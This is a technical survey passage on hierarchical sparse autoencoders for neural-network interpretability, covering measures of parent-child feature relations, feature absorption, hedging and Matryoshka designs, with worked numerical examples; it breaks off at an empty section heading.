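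Features can have a high Jaccard index without being redundant. "Headlight" and "number plate" might both be children of "car" and appear together in most photographs of cars, but they are different parts. Two breeds of dog usually appear separately, so the same overlap between breed features would more strongly suggest redundancy. Any threshold for removing duplicates should depend on whether the children are kinds of the parent or parts of it. Grandien and colleagues leave open how to distinguish very similar features from redundant ones automatically.

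In Luo and colleagues' forest HSAE, siblings seem to be related without being duplicates. The researchers plotted the model's activations in two dimensions, and inputs that activated siblings lay closer together than those that activated unrelated features. But siblings were active together no more often than in ordinary SAEs, probably in part because the sparsity penalty discourages using two similar features where one would do. The plots cover only a few examples.

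### Judgements by language models and people

A more direct test than comparing embeddings is to ask a language model whether two features form a hierarchy. Luo and colleagues asked Qwen3-Max about 5,000 links from their forest HSAE. For each feature, they provided 10 texts on which it was most active and 5 sampled in proportion to activation, with the active words marked. The model answered yes or no to whether one concept was a subset or a more specific version of the other, and gave its confidence.

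Qwen3-Max, the judge, accepted more links from the forest HSAE than from a hierarchy built from separately trained SAEs. This is better evidence of meaning than activation statistics, because the judge can distinguish concepts that often appear together from concepts where one is a kind of the other. But Luo and colleagues did not ask it which feature was the parent. A hierarchy with every link reversed would get the same result, so the test cannot replace a check on specificity. They also do not report how often the judge accepted random pairs, which would show how lenient it was.

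Wittenmayer and colleagues instead asked people to rate how related two concepts were, from 1 to 5. They showed participants 990 linked pairs and 110 random ones, with three images for each feature and the relevant regions highlighted. The links came from an SAE trained on small patches of images, which helps to avoid linking "cow" to "field" just because both are in the same photograph. The links cover parts as well as kinds, such as "turtle shell" and "leatherback turtle" under "turtle".

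People rated most of the linked pairs as mostly or fully related. The researchers excluded anyone who rated a random pair above 3, reasoning that they had probably misunderstood the task or answered at random. This should remove careless or overly generous answers, but it also partly explains the low ratings for random pairs among the remaining 158 participants. A more basic limitation is that related features need not form a hierarchy. Roosters and hens are closely related, and two copies of the same feature even more so, but neither pair is a parent and child.

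Wittenmayer and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.5, to check the direction of the links. Its answers matched the links' direction in 79.79% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. This figure covers only pairs whose concepts were consistent and related. If, for example, 70% of all links met those conditions, only about 56% of all links would be consistent, related and in the right direction.

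## When parent and child should be active together

Two features can have well-matched labels and still not behave like a parent and child when the SAE runs. For example, a "tennis" feature may sit above "tennis serve" in the hierarchy graph but be inactive on a photograph of a serve. Four of Grandien and colleagues' seven requirements therefore concern activations, which researchers can check without embeddings, language models or human raters.

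### Four measures on six inputs

Let $f_p$ and $f_c$ be the activations of a parent and a child on an input. The four measures are:

- Implication is the share of the child's inputs on which the parent is active too, $P(f_p > 0 \mid f_c > 0)$.
- Dominance is the share of inputs with both features active on which the parent is at least as strong as the child, $P(f_p \ge f_c \mid f_p > 0,\ f_c > 0)$.
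- Refinement is the share of the parent's inputs on which at least one of its children is active, $P(\max_c f_c > 0 \mid f_p > 0)$.
- Conditional correlation is the rank correlation between $f_p$ and the activation of the strongest child, $\max_c f_c$, over the inputs where at least one child is active.

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. It is 1 if the parent's activation always rises when the child's does, and −1 if it always falls when the child's rises.

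Suppose a parent has a single child, and their activations on six inputs are:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Child | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The child is active on five inputs and the parent on four of those, so implication is 4/5. On two of those four inputs the parent is at least as strong as the child, so dominance is 2/4. The parent is active on five inputs, four of them with the child, so refinement is 4/5. The correlation uses inputs 1 to 5, where the parent falls steadily as the child rises, so it is −1. The link looks fairly sound if we only check which features are active, but the parent is weakest where the child is strongest. Grandien and colleagues call this pattern soft absorption, and training for sparsity encourages it.

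Their rule for finding links would reject this pair. It weights each input by the child's activation, so the parent covers 14 out of 20, or 70%, which is below the 90% threshold. But if the parent's activation on input 5 were just 1, coverage would be 100% and the rule would accept the link, even though the correlation would still be −1.

The correlation includes inputs where the parent is inactive, so it doesn't measure only gradual weakening. Suppose the (parent, child) activations on five inputs were (2,2), (3,3), (4,4), (5,5) and (0,6). The parent would match the child perfectly on the first four inputs, but the fifth would lower the correlation from 1 to about −0.16.

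Pooling several children's activations into one correlation with the parent can also mislead. Suppose child A has activations of 1 and 2 when the parent is at 5 and 6, and child B has activations of 8 and 9 when the parent is at 3 and 4. The parent rises with each child, yet the rank correlation over all four inputs is −0.6, because B's activations are larger than A's but occur with lower parent activations.

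All four measures also depend on what counts as active. Grandien and colleagues keep the 64 largest activations on each image and treat the rest as zero. A weak "animal" activation might make the top 64 in a plain portrait of a dog but not in a busy street scene, even if its value is the same in both.

On real SAEs, measures of presence and strength often give different results. In the plain TopK SAE, Grandien and colleagues found high implication but low dominance and correlation. The high implication is weak evidence for the hierarchy, because the rule for finding links had selected for it. The two Matryoshka SAEs generally scored better on the activation measures. Average correlation was positive for every SAE, but each had many parents whose activation fell as their children's rose.

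### Comparing the strengths of two features

Strictly, an activation is only a multiplier in the reconstruction, and nothing puts two features on the same scale of certainty. Grandien and colleagues, however, treat an activation as the strength of the evidence for a concept. If activations were probabilities, dominance would follow from implication, since an animal can't be more likely to be a poodle than to be a dog.

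Even if activations did measure certainty, dominance would not suit every parent-child link. The "chickens" feature that Grandien and colleagues found had eggs among its children, but an egg is not a kind of chicken. A picture can be strong evidence of an egg and only weak evidence that a chicken laid it, so the egg feature may reasonably be the stronger one. Grandien and colleagues therefore expect dominance and correlation to hold on average over a dataset rather than on every input.

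There is also a mathematical reason for caution. Peng and colleagues point out that if a parent is active whenever its child is, the same activation vector has many equally sparse descriptions. With decoder directions $d_p$ and $d_c$, and any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$f_p\, d_p + f_c\, d_c = (f_p + \lambda f_c)\, d_p + f_c\,(d_c - \lambda d_p).$$

The right-hand side has a stronger parent and a child with a different direction, but it gives exactly the same reconstruction, and each feature is active on the same inputs as before.

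Inputs 1 to 4 of the example show how much this can matter. With $\lambda = 2$, the parent's activations change from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 9, 10, 11 and 12. If the original directions are perpendicular, the child's new direction has length $\sqrt{5}$. Rescaling it to length one changes the child's activations to about 4.5, 6.7, 8.9 and 11.2. Dominance on these inputs therefore goes from 2/4 to 4/4, and the correlation goes from −1 to 1. (Input 5 doesn't qualify, because the change would switch on a parent that was inactive.)

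Implication and refinement depend only on when each feature is active, so they are the same for both descriptions. Dominance and correlation can change with the description the SAE learns. Peng and colleagues therefore prove only that a large enough SAE will have features that are active at the right times for a parent and its children, and their experiments also compare when features are active. Activation strength still matters in practice. For example, a researcher who uses the "dog" activation to judge how prominent a dog is in a picture would be misled if that activation dropped for every clearly recognisable poodle.

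Dominance is particularly misleading on its own because it ignores inputs where the parent is inactive. In the alternative graph that Grandien and colleagues built for the matching-pursuit SAE, dominance was 0.94, but implication was only 0.12. The parents were nearly always stronger than their children on the few inputs where both were active, but they were inactive on the other 88% of the inputs that activated the children.

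### Parents without an active child

Refinement doesn't have to be perfect, because a parent can be active with no suitable child. A simple drawing of a dog may not show any breed, and a photograph may show a breed for which the SAE has no feature. Peng and colleagues found a chain of features from "music" through "jazz" to "John Coltrane", but many texts about jazz don't mention any particular musician.

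Refinement also has an upper limit that depends on how often the children are active. Suppose "dog" is active on 10,000 images and has five breeds as children, each active on 200. At most 1,000 of the dog images can have an active child, so refinement cannot exceed 10%, even if every link is correct. This may partly explain why, in the nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE, top-level parents were rarely active with their children, while deeper parents often were.

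High refinement is not always a good sign either. If a parent has one child that is active on exactly the same inputs, both implication and refinement are 100%, but the child adds nothing. The deeper levels of that Matryoshka SAE, where refinement was highest, also had the most overlap between siblings.

Luo and colleagues apply a stricter rule to the forest HSAE. A parent should be active exactly when at least one of its children is. They measure violations with the Hamming distance, the number of places where two lists of on-and-off values differ. In the six-input example, the distance is 2 because the child is active without the parent on input 5, and the parent is active without the child on input 6. Input 5 breaks the basic idea of a hierarchy, but input 6 may just be a generic example of the parent.

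The full forest HSAE had a distance of 21.3, compared with 29.7 when Luo and colleagues removed the training term that ties parents to their children. These distances are counts rather than rates, so we can infer from them that the term helps, but not how often the rule holds. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a child can be active without its parent, which is impossible in a Tree SAE for a child and its assigned parent.

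Luo and colleagues also report the average probability, over all links, that a child is active when its parent is, and treat a higher value as better. This measure favours parents with few children. If ten equally common breeds divide up all the inputs that activate "dog", each breed is active on only 10% of them, even though refinement is 100%.

Refinement also depends heavily on how many features the designers allow to be active. In the H-SAE that Grandien and colleagues trained, 32 parents are active on each input and each keeps exactly one child, so refinement is high by design. Even a generic drawing of a dog must activate one of the children. In the sparsest two-layer Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues, 26 features are active in the first layer and 6 in the second. Each child has only one parent, so at most 6 of the 26 can have an active child.

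The forest HSAE aims for 50 active features at every level but leaves 20% of child features without a parent. If those features are active as often as the others, about 40 active children have parents:

| SAE | Active parent-level features | Active children with a parent | Largest possible share of the parent level with an active child |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-SAE | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| Forest HSAE, two adjacent levels | 50 | about 40 | about 80% |
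| Tree SAE, two layers | 26 | at most 6 | 23% |

These limits would prevent the forest HSAE from satisfying its own rule perfectly if every parent-level feature had children. They are unrelated to whether the hierarchies make sense.

### Whether siblings may be active together

Researchers also disagree about whether siblings should be active on the same input. Muchane and colleagues treat children as the possible values of their parent's concept. In the geometry that inspired H-SAE, "dog" has one feature for whether something is a dog, and each breed is a point in a small separate subspace. A dog normally has only one breed, so sibling breeds are alternatives. Peng and colleagues make a similar assumption in their proof about hierarchies, where each parent has two children and exactly one of them is active at a time. Their assumption excludes a dog whose breed isn't specified and a picture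 that contains both a poodle and a beagle.

Cao and colleagues consider low overlap between siblings desirable, reasoning that children that are often active together would represent the same concept. Siblings in their Tree SAEs were active together less than 3% of the time, which they take as evidence that the children cover different cases of the parent.

That reasoning works better for kinds than for parts, since headlights and number plates appear together without being duplicates. It also works better for single tokens than for whole images. Cao and colleagues studied GPT-2, where a token cannot be both a comma and a question mark, but one photograph can contain several kinds of dog.

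Sparsity also keeps the overlap low. When only six of thousands of second-layer features are active, two siblings will seldom be active together even if their concepts are compatible. The average feature in the sparsest of these SAEs is active on about one token in 770, so two unrelated features would overlap even less than 3% of the time. The 3% figure makes widespread duplication unlikely, but it is not strong evidence that the children divide up the parent's concept well.

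Grandien and colleagues make no assumption about siblings, and they found large differences between SAEs. On CLIP, the average Jaccard index between siblings was 0.32 for the nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE, 0.02 for the plain TopK SAE and 0.00 for H-SAE. H-SAE's index is zero because its design allows only one child of each parent to be active at a time.

Some earlier work built the idea that siblings are alternatives into a measure of hierarchy. *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) suggested that SAEs contain "feature families" of related concepts. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the method in more detail. They trained SAEs on embeddings of paper abstracts, about 272,000 from astronomy and 153,000 from machine learning, and kept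 only features that a language model could describe well.

They first linked two features if one was active on more than 10% of the abstracts that activated the other, a far looser threshold than the 90% that Grandien and colleagues require. They kept the strongest set of these links that contained no loops, and made the more frequently active feature in each link the parent. They then removed the parents and repeated the process to find smaller families.

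To check the result, O'Neill and colleagues compared how often children were active with their parent and how often they were active with one another. For SAEs with 16 active features, the ratio was typically about 11 in astronomy and 2.4 in machine learning. With 64 active features, it fell to 6.9 in astronomy and 1.2 in machine learning, where children were active with one another almost as often as with their parent.

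However, a high ratio can occur without a real hierarchy. Suppose one feature is active on 20% of abstracts, several others are each active on 2%, and all are independent. The frequent feature would be active with each of the others on 0.4% of abstracts, while any two of the others would be active together on 0.04%. The ratio would be 10, and every link to the frequent feature would pass the 10% threshold. Because the method always makes the more frequent feature the parent, chance alone should produce ratios above 1.

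### Why activation coverage is not enough

The same problem arises when researchers use implication to find links. Cao and colleagues call this rule activation coverage, and argue that real parent-child pairs must pass it but that unrelated pairs often do too.

The simplest false positive comes from a feature that is active almost everywhere. If it is active on 95% of inputs, it will cover about 95% of any unrelated feature's inputs by chance, enough to pass a 90% threshold. Chance links are also more likely when the child is rarely active. Grandien and colleagues keep features that are active on as few as 20 images. If a feature is active on only 20 images and equally strong on each, an unrelated feature that is active on 80% of all images has about a one in five chance of covering at least 18 of them, or 90%.

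To address such features, Grandien and colleagues limit how many children a parent may have. Without this limit, the graph for the plain TopK SAE was larger, but its features were less coherent and refinement was lower.

Cao and colleagues describe a more puzzling feature in a four-layer Tree SAE. It was active on 20% of tokens, but they could not identify a concept for it. Its decoder direction was close to the direction in which the model's activations vary most. Even so, it had perfect coverage of most of the less frequent features they could interpret, which would make it their parent.

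They attribute this to how often the feature is active, but that cannot be the whole explanation. A feature active on 20% of tokens should cover only about 20% of an unrelated feature's tokens. Perfect coverage means the interpretable features are active only on tokens within that 20%. The dense feature may respond to some general property of those tokens, such as their position or how much content they carry. Whatever it responds to, the features are statistically dependent but do not share a concept.

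Dividing coverage by how often the parent is active overall would correct for chance. The dense feature, with perfect coverage and an overall rate of 20%, would score 5. A parent that is active on 0.5% of all tokens but 95% of its child's tokens would score 190. Dividing this way would rank very frequent features lower, though it might also penalise features that represent broad concepts.

It would not help with the time feature mentioned earlier, which had perfect coverage of a feature for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature is not active everywhere, and it also has sensible children, including one for "Monday". But its activation on the political words was always low. Coverage treats any activation above zero as full presence, so a weak activation of the time feature counts as much as its strong activation on "today". The weighting that Grandien and colleagues use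 doesn't solve this, because it depends on the child's activation strength rather than the parent's.

Training a Tree SAE can even encourage such weak activations. If a political feature were assigned as the child of a time feature during training, it could activate only when the time feature did, but any time-feature activation above zero would be enough. The SAE could therefore easily satisfy the rule by keeping the time feature faintly active on political words. Cao and colleagues also found an unrelated pair with coverage of 0.98 in a Matryoshka SAE, so the problem also occurs outside Tree SAEs.

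Coverage is still informative on average. Cao and colleagues took 100 parents from plain TopK SAEs and, for each one, ranked the 20 features it covered best. The higher the coverage, the more closely the parent's decoder direction tended to match the child's concept. Cao and colleagues therefore keep coverage as one condition and add a second on what the two features contribute to the reconstruction.

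Giving less weight to weak parent activations would remove the link between time and politics, but a test by Cao and colleagues suggests that it makes the measure worse overall. They compared four versions of masked cosine similarity, an older measure that compares two features' activations on the inputs where the child is active. The versions differed in whether they used the strength of the activations or only their presence, and in whether they adjusted the score for the features' maximum activations, which was meant to remove spurious weak links. The best version used only presence with no adjustment, and the worst used strength with the adjustment. One likely reason is that many real parents also activate weakly where their children activate strongly, so a rule that discards weak parents would discard good links too.

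## Feature absorption: why sparse training silences parents

In soft absorption, a parent activates less strongly as its child activates more strongly. In the extreme case, hard absorption, the parent is inactive on inputs where a more specific child activates in its place. Both result from training an SAE to use few features at a time, so they are hard to remove without making the SAE less sparse.

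### The word missing from "starts with S"

Chanin and colleagues discovered hard absorption with a spelling task. They gave the language model Gemma 2 2B a few example words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a word starts with that letter. The probes are a reference for judging the SAE's features. The probe for S, for example, shows which words the activations represent as starting with S.

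In one SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often its activations are correct with how many S words it detects, is 0.81 out of 1. In a sample prompt full of S words, it activates on all of them except "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly, and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", activates on that word instead.

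Feature 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But on "short", feature 1085 activates about five times as strongly as feature 6510 normally does, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

To test whether the model uses that contribution, Chanin and colleagues set features to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from the feature before repeating the test. The "short" feature therefore carries the first-letter information that the "starts with S" feature should carry.

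Someone who looked only at the inputs that most activate feature 6510 would see nothing wrong. It is harmless that the feature misses the word "short", but a similar gap in a feature for bias or deceptive behaviour could mislead an auditor.

### Absorption across hundreds of SAEs

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a general measure, the absorption rate:

1. For each letter, find the feature or features that act as its detector. Some letters need two, such as one for "L" and one for "l".
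2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these detectors is active.
3. On each of these words, estimate the effect of setting each active feature to zero. The word counts as absorbed if one feature's effect is clearly larger than any other's and its decoder direction contains some of the probe's direction.
4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

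They found absorption in every SAE they tested. These included hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and others they trained for two other language models, some with a sparsity penalty and some with TopK. Absorption was more common in larger SAEs and in sparser ones, but no size or sparsity they tested eliminated it.

The rate is probably an underestimate, because it ignores cases where several features together take over the detector's role or where the detector is still weakly active. The measurement also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer. First letters are also an unusual hierarchy, so the rate for spelling may differ from the rate for a hierarchy like dogs and poodles.

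Researchers who recover hierarchies from activations also miss hard absorption. The "starts with S" feature is never active on "short", so its activation coverage there is zero and the usual rule doesn't link the two features. The hierarchy graph therefore omits the worst-affected pairs.

### Why a silent parent is cheaper

Suppose a parent concept is present on 50% of inputs and a child concept on 20%, always together with the parent. Their directions $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular and have length one, and each concept has strength 1 whenever it is present. An SAE can represent them in two ways:

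| Input | Share of inputs | Active features, honest coding | Active features, absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 30% | Parent | Parent |
| Parent and child | 20% | Parent and child | Child |
| Neither | 50% | None | None |
| **Average number active** | | **0.7** | **0.5** |

With absorption, the child's decoder direction is $p + c$ instead of $c$, so the child feature alone reconstructs both concepts. The reconstruction is exact with or without absorption, but absorption activates fewer features. An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern by giving the parent feature the encoder vector $p - c$. Its activation is then 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p + c$.

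Chanin and colleagues prove that partial absorption pays too. Let $\delta$ be the amount of the parent's direction that moves into the child, from 0 (honest) to 1 (full absorption). When both concepts are present, the parent's activation is $1 - \delta$, the child's is 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1 - \delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c.$$

The average total activation is

$$0.3 + 0.2\,(2 - \delta) = 0.7 - 0.2\,\delta,$$

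so every increase in $\delta$ lowers the sparsity penalty without affecting the reconstruction. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one. If we keep it at length one, the child's activation has to rise to $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. The total then falls less, from 0.7 to about 0.58, but it still falls all the way.

A TopK SAE limits the number of active features rather than their total strength, so absorption makes room for another feature only if it silences the parent completely.

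The same thing happens in SAEs trained on artificial data. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-feature SAE on inputs generated from four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the parent's feature stopped activating whenever the child was present, and the child's decoder direction contained both concepts. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated concepts perfectly.

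Absorption arguably loses no information, since the child's direction still contains the parent's. Feature 6510 would then just need a more accurate label, "starts with S, unless a more specific feature covers the word". With that meaning, however, it is no longer a parent of "short" in the sense of being implied by it. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use absorption to find hierarchies, because it leaves a mismatch between encoder and decoder. In the example, full absorption gives the child's decoder direction a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $p$, while the parent's encoder vector points partly away from $c$.

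### Children that collapse into their parent

A cost comparison by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, concerns inputs on which several children of the same parent are active. Each child's direction is $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the parent's direction, $r_i$ is the part specific to that child, and $\alpha$ is the size of that part. All these directions are perpendicular and have length one. With $k$ active children, the input is

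$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i .$$

Suppose each active feature costs $\lambda$. An SAE with a separate feature for each child reconstructs $x$ exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. An SAE with one shared feature for $v$ pays only $\lambda$, but it misses the child-specific parts and has a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared feature is cheaper when $\lambda + \alpha^2 k < \lambda k$, which means

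$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

For $k = 3$ and $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.75. The table shows the total cost below, at and above it, along with the cost of a full hierarchy that has the parent and all three child-specific parts as separate active features:

| Code | $\lambda = 0.6$ | $\lambda = 0.75$ | $\lambda = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three child features | 1.8 | 2.25 | 2.7 |
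| One shared parent feature | 2.1 | 2.25 | 2.4 |
| Parent and three child-specific features | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The full hierarchy is never optimal, because it always uses one more feature than the three child features, and both reconstruct the input exactly. Zhang and colleagues show that keeping the parent and only some of the child-specific parts never beats both of the simpler codes either.

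The threshold falls as more children are active, from 1.0 with two towards 0.5 with very many. With one active child there is no threshold, because the child's own feature incurs the same sparsity penalty as the shared one and leaves no error. Collapsing sibling features that are never active together, such as those for individual dog breeds on single tokens, therefore brings no benefit in this model.

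Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for this collapse of the children into the parent, but Chanin and colleagues used it for the reverse, where the parent disappears into a child. Each child feature in the table's first row contains the parent's direction $v$, so the code that Zhang and colleagues contrast with absorption is full absorption in Chanin's sense.

Zhang and colleagues are aware that the word has several meanings, and they distinguish three:

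- Structural absorption concerns which directions the SAE has learned, in particular whether the parent's direction has replaced the children's.
- Per-input absorption concerns whether a child feature activates on a particular input that contains its concept.
- Subset skipping concerns whether a feature misses some of the inputs that its concept covers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this meaning to Chanin and colleagues, though they describe the child as skipping inputs, when in the original it is the parent.

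The threshold predicts only structural absorption, so an SAE could have a lower absorption rate on the spelling task and still be more likely to merge its child features.

To check the formula, Zhang and colleagues calculated the costs on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. The switch always came within 15% of the prediction, but this is weak evidence because the calculation compares the same two codes as the formula. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and in 12 of 16 settings they switched within one active feature of the predicted point. In the other four, which had the largest families, the SAEs kept a parent feature alongside child-specific ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested the prediction on a real language model, but only using the directions of its SAE features.

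### Two Matryoshka designs

The nested-dictionary Matryoshka SAE makes a silent parent expensive. Bussmann and colleagues choose several dictionary sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and add up the reconstruction errors for all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \|x - \hat{x}_{m_j}\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_{m}$ uses only the first $m$ features. (A further term keeps features from falling out of use.) Suppose the parent is in the first group, the child is in a later one, and the input is $p + c$. If the parent is active, the first group reconstructs $p$ and misses only $c$, a squared error of 1. If the parent is silent, the first group reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. The later child feature can't repair this, because it has no part in the first reconstruction.

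Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea on a toy tree of 20 concepts, each with its own direction. A concept could be present only if its parent was, and each link had its own probability. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on these inputs, each with 20 features. The ordinary SAE's parent features stayed inactive when their children were active. The Matryoshka SAE's parents stayed active, and its decoder directions matched the true ones almost exactly. The test was favourable, though, because it relied on two numbers that nobody knows for a real model. The SAEs had exactly as many features as there were concepts, and the researchers steered the Matryoshka SAE towards the true average of 1.23 active concepts.

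They found similar behaviour in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had one for "Lily" and another for female names that still activated on "Lily".

On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one feature per first letter on average, rather than three. But it explained 70% of the variation in the model's activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

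The nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues reconstructs each input several times, first from only the features most active on that input and then from progressively more of them. The groups therefore vary by input, so a feature can belong to the coarse reconstruction of one input and only to the finer reconstruction of another.

The reason this should protect parents is less obvious, because if only one feature is allowed for $p + c$, a feature that combines the two is still the best choice. Even so, Grandien and colleagues found that specific features were active together with general parents more often and more consistently than in the nested-dictionary design. The nested-dictionary SAE mostly learned general features, and its children were no more reliably specific than expected by chance. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the nested-dictionary SAE reduces absorption,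 but that its parents and children are active together mainly when both are rather abstract.

One possible reason comes from the HiPACE calculation. Once a feature for the parent's direction is in place, activating a child-specific feature adds a penalty of $\lambda$ and removes an error of $\alpha^2$, so it lowers the loss only if $\lambda < \alpha^2$. In the example with three children, this lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.6$, an ordinary SAE would use all three child features, while a Matryoshka SAE would use only the parent. Zhang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because it assumes that the smallest group learns the parent's direction.

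The forest HSAE also has less absorption than SAEs of the same sizes trained separately, although Luo and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. Their scores run the other way from the absorption rate, so higher is better:

| Dictionary size | Forest HSAE | Separately trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| 4,096 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| 8,192 | 0.951 | 0.901 |
| 16,384 | 0.922 | 0.844 |

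The advantage appears only as the dictionary grows and absorption gets worse. If the scores are one minus the share of absorbed cases, the forest HSAE halved absorption at the largest size, from 0.156 to 0.078. Luo and colleagues compare this with the Matryoshka result and suggest that training with a hierarchy may reduce absorption. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the largest SAE here has a quarter as many features as the one Bussmann and colleagues tested.

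### Hedging, the price of a narrow dictionary

A different problem can arise when an SAE has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately. The SAE may then mix part of one concept into the feature for the other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this hedging and traced it to the reconstruction error.

Suppose we ignore the offsets and give the SAE only one feature for the same parent and child as before, present on 50% and 20% of inputs. If the feature points along $p$, it reconstructs the parent perfectly but misses the child, for an average squared error of 0.2. The best direction is $2p + c$, a blend of parent and child, which lowers the average squared error to 0.1.

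A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the blend. The child never occurs without the parent, so the mixed feature is active no more often than a pure one. In their experiment with a single feature, the child was present on 20% of the parent's inputs. The feature contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, close to the 0.24 that the calculation above gives for their numbers.

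| | Hard absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Features in the SAE | Parent and child both have one | Only one of the two concepts has one |
| Effect on the parent feature | It misses some of its inputs | Its direction includes part of the child |
| Encoder and decoder | Affected differently | Affected alike |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | Larger | Smaller |
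| Requires | A hierarchy | Any correlation |

Hedging doesn't require the concepts to form a hierarchy. If two concepts seldom occur together, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other. Zhang and colleagues describe hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder, and they take a close match as a sign of little hedging. By the original definition, hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, so a close match can't rule it out.

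To measure hedging in SAEs for language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old feature had contained part of a new feature's concept, its decoder direction should lose that part. They compared the result with a copy of the SAE that had the same extra training but no new features, and corrected for chance. Every SAE they tested, with dictionary sizes from 128 to 65,536, showed some hedging, and it was much worse at 4,096 features and below.

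In one case, a single added feature came to represent the style sheets that a web page loads. The old feature that changed most along the new direction responded to "rel", the attribute web pages use for linking to style sheets and other files. The broader feature had apparently included the narrower concept.

The early groups of a nested-dictionary Matryoshka SAE, where the most general parents should be, are narrow SAEs and so are prone to hedging. A hedged parent that points along $2p + c$ has an activation of 0.89 on $p$ alone and 1.34 on $p + c$. Hedging therefore makes a parent activate more strongly when its child is present, which can raise dominance and conditional correlation even though the parent's concept is less pure.

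Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so the two can cancel out. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues give the reconstruction error of each Matryoshka group its own weight. On artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 for the inner group gave almost perfect features. On Gemma 2 2B, they made each group's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger group. This improved several measures over both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka SAE, and the absorption rate stayed low. But pairs of features differ in how often they occur together, so no single weight can balance hedging and absorption for all of them.

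### Soft absorption

The absorption rate counts only parents that are completely inactive. *A is for Absorption* also contains an early example of what Grandien and colleagues later called soft absorption. Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent concept vary in their artificial data and found these activations:

| Strength of parent concept | Strength of child concept | Parent feature | Child feature |
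|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1.26 |

The numbers fit the earlier formula with $\delta = 0.78$. The child feature always contributes 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent feature supplies the rest: 0.22 in the second row and 0.12 in the third. In the last row nothing is left to supply, so the parent is inactive. The same pair of features can show soft absorption on one input and hard absorption on another, depending on how strong the parent concept is.

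Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. When the child concept occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent feature activated at only 0.67 on inputs with both concepts, compared with 1 on inputs with only the parent.

If the child's strength varies instead, the parent feature's activation falls as the child gets stronger. For example, if the parent concept always has strength 5, the child concept has strengths of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and $\delta$ is 0.5, the parent feature's activations are 4, 3, 2 and 1. They fall steadily, as in the earlier six-input example.

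Grandien and colleagues found that both Matryoshka designs reduce hard absorption but remain prone to soft absorption. In H-SAE, parents and children are reliably active together, but their activation strengths are poorly correlated. Because the same patterns appeared with three different image encoders and at different depths of the hierarchy, Grandien and colleagues attribute them to how SAEs are trained rather than to the models they are trained on.

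The designs suggest why soft absorption persists. In the nested-dictionary example, silencing the parent raises the first group's squared error by 1, but weakening it from 1 to 0.8 raises the error by only 0.04, so even a small sparsity penalty can make weakening it worthwhile. The nested loss also gives no special treatment to a parent and child in the same group, and the first group that Bussmann and colleagues used on Gemma had 2,048 features, enough for many such pairs. In H-SAE and Tree SAE, a child can activate even when its parent is only faintly active.

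Grandien and colleagues think removing both forms may require rethinking the sparsity constraints. They suggest that a less sparse SAE whose parents and children activate consistently could be more useful than a sparser one with no meaningful structure.

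## What parent and child should each contribute to the reconstruction

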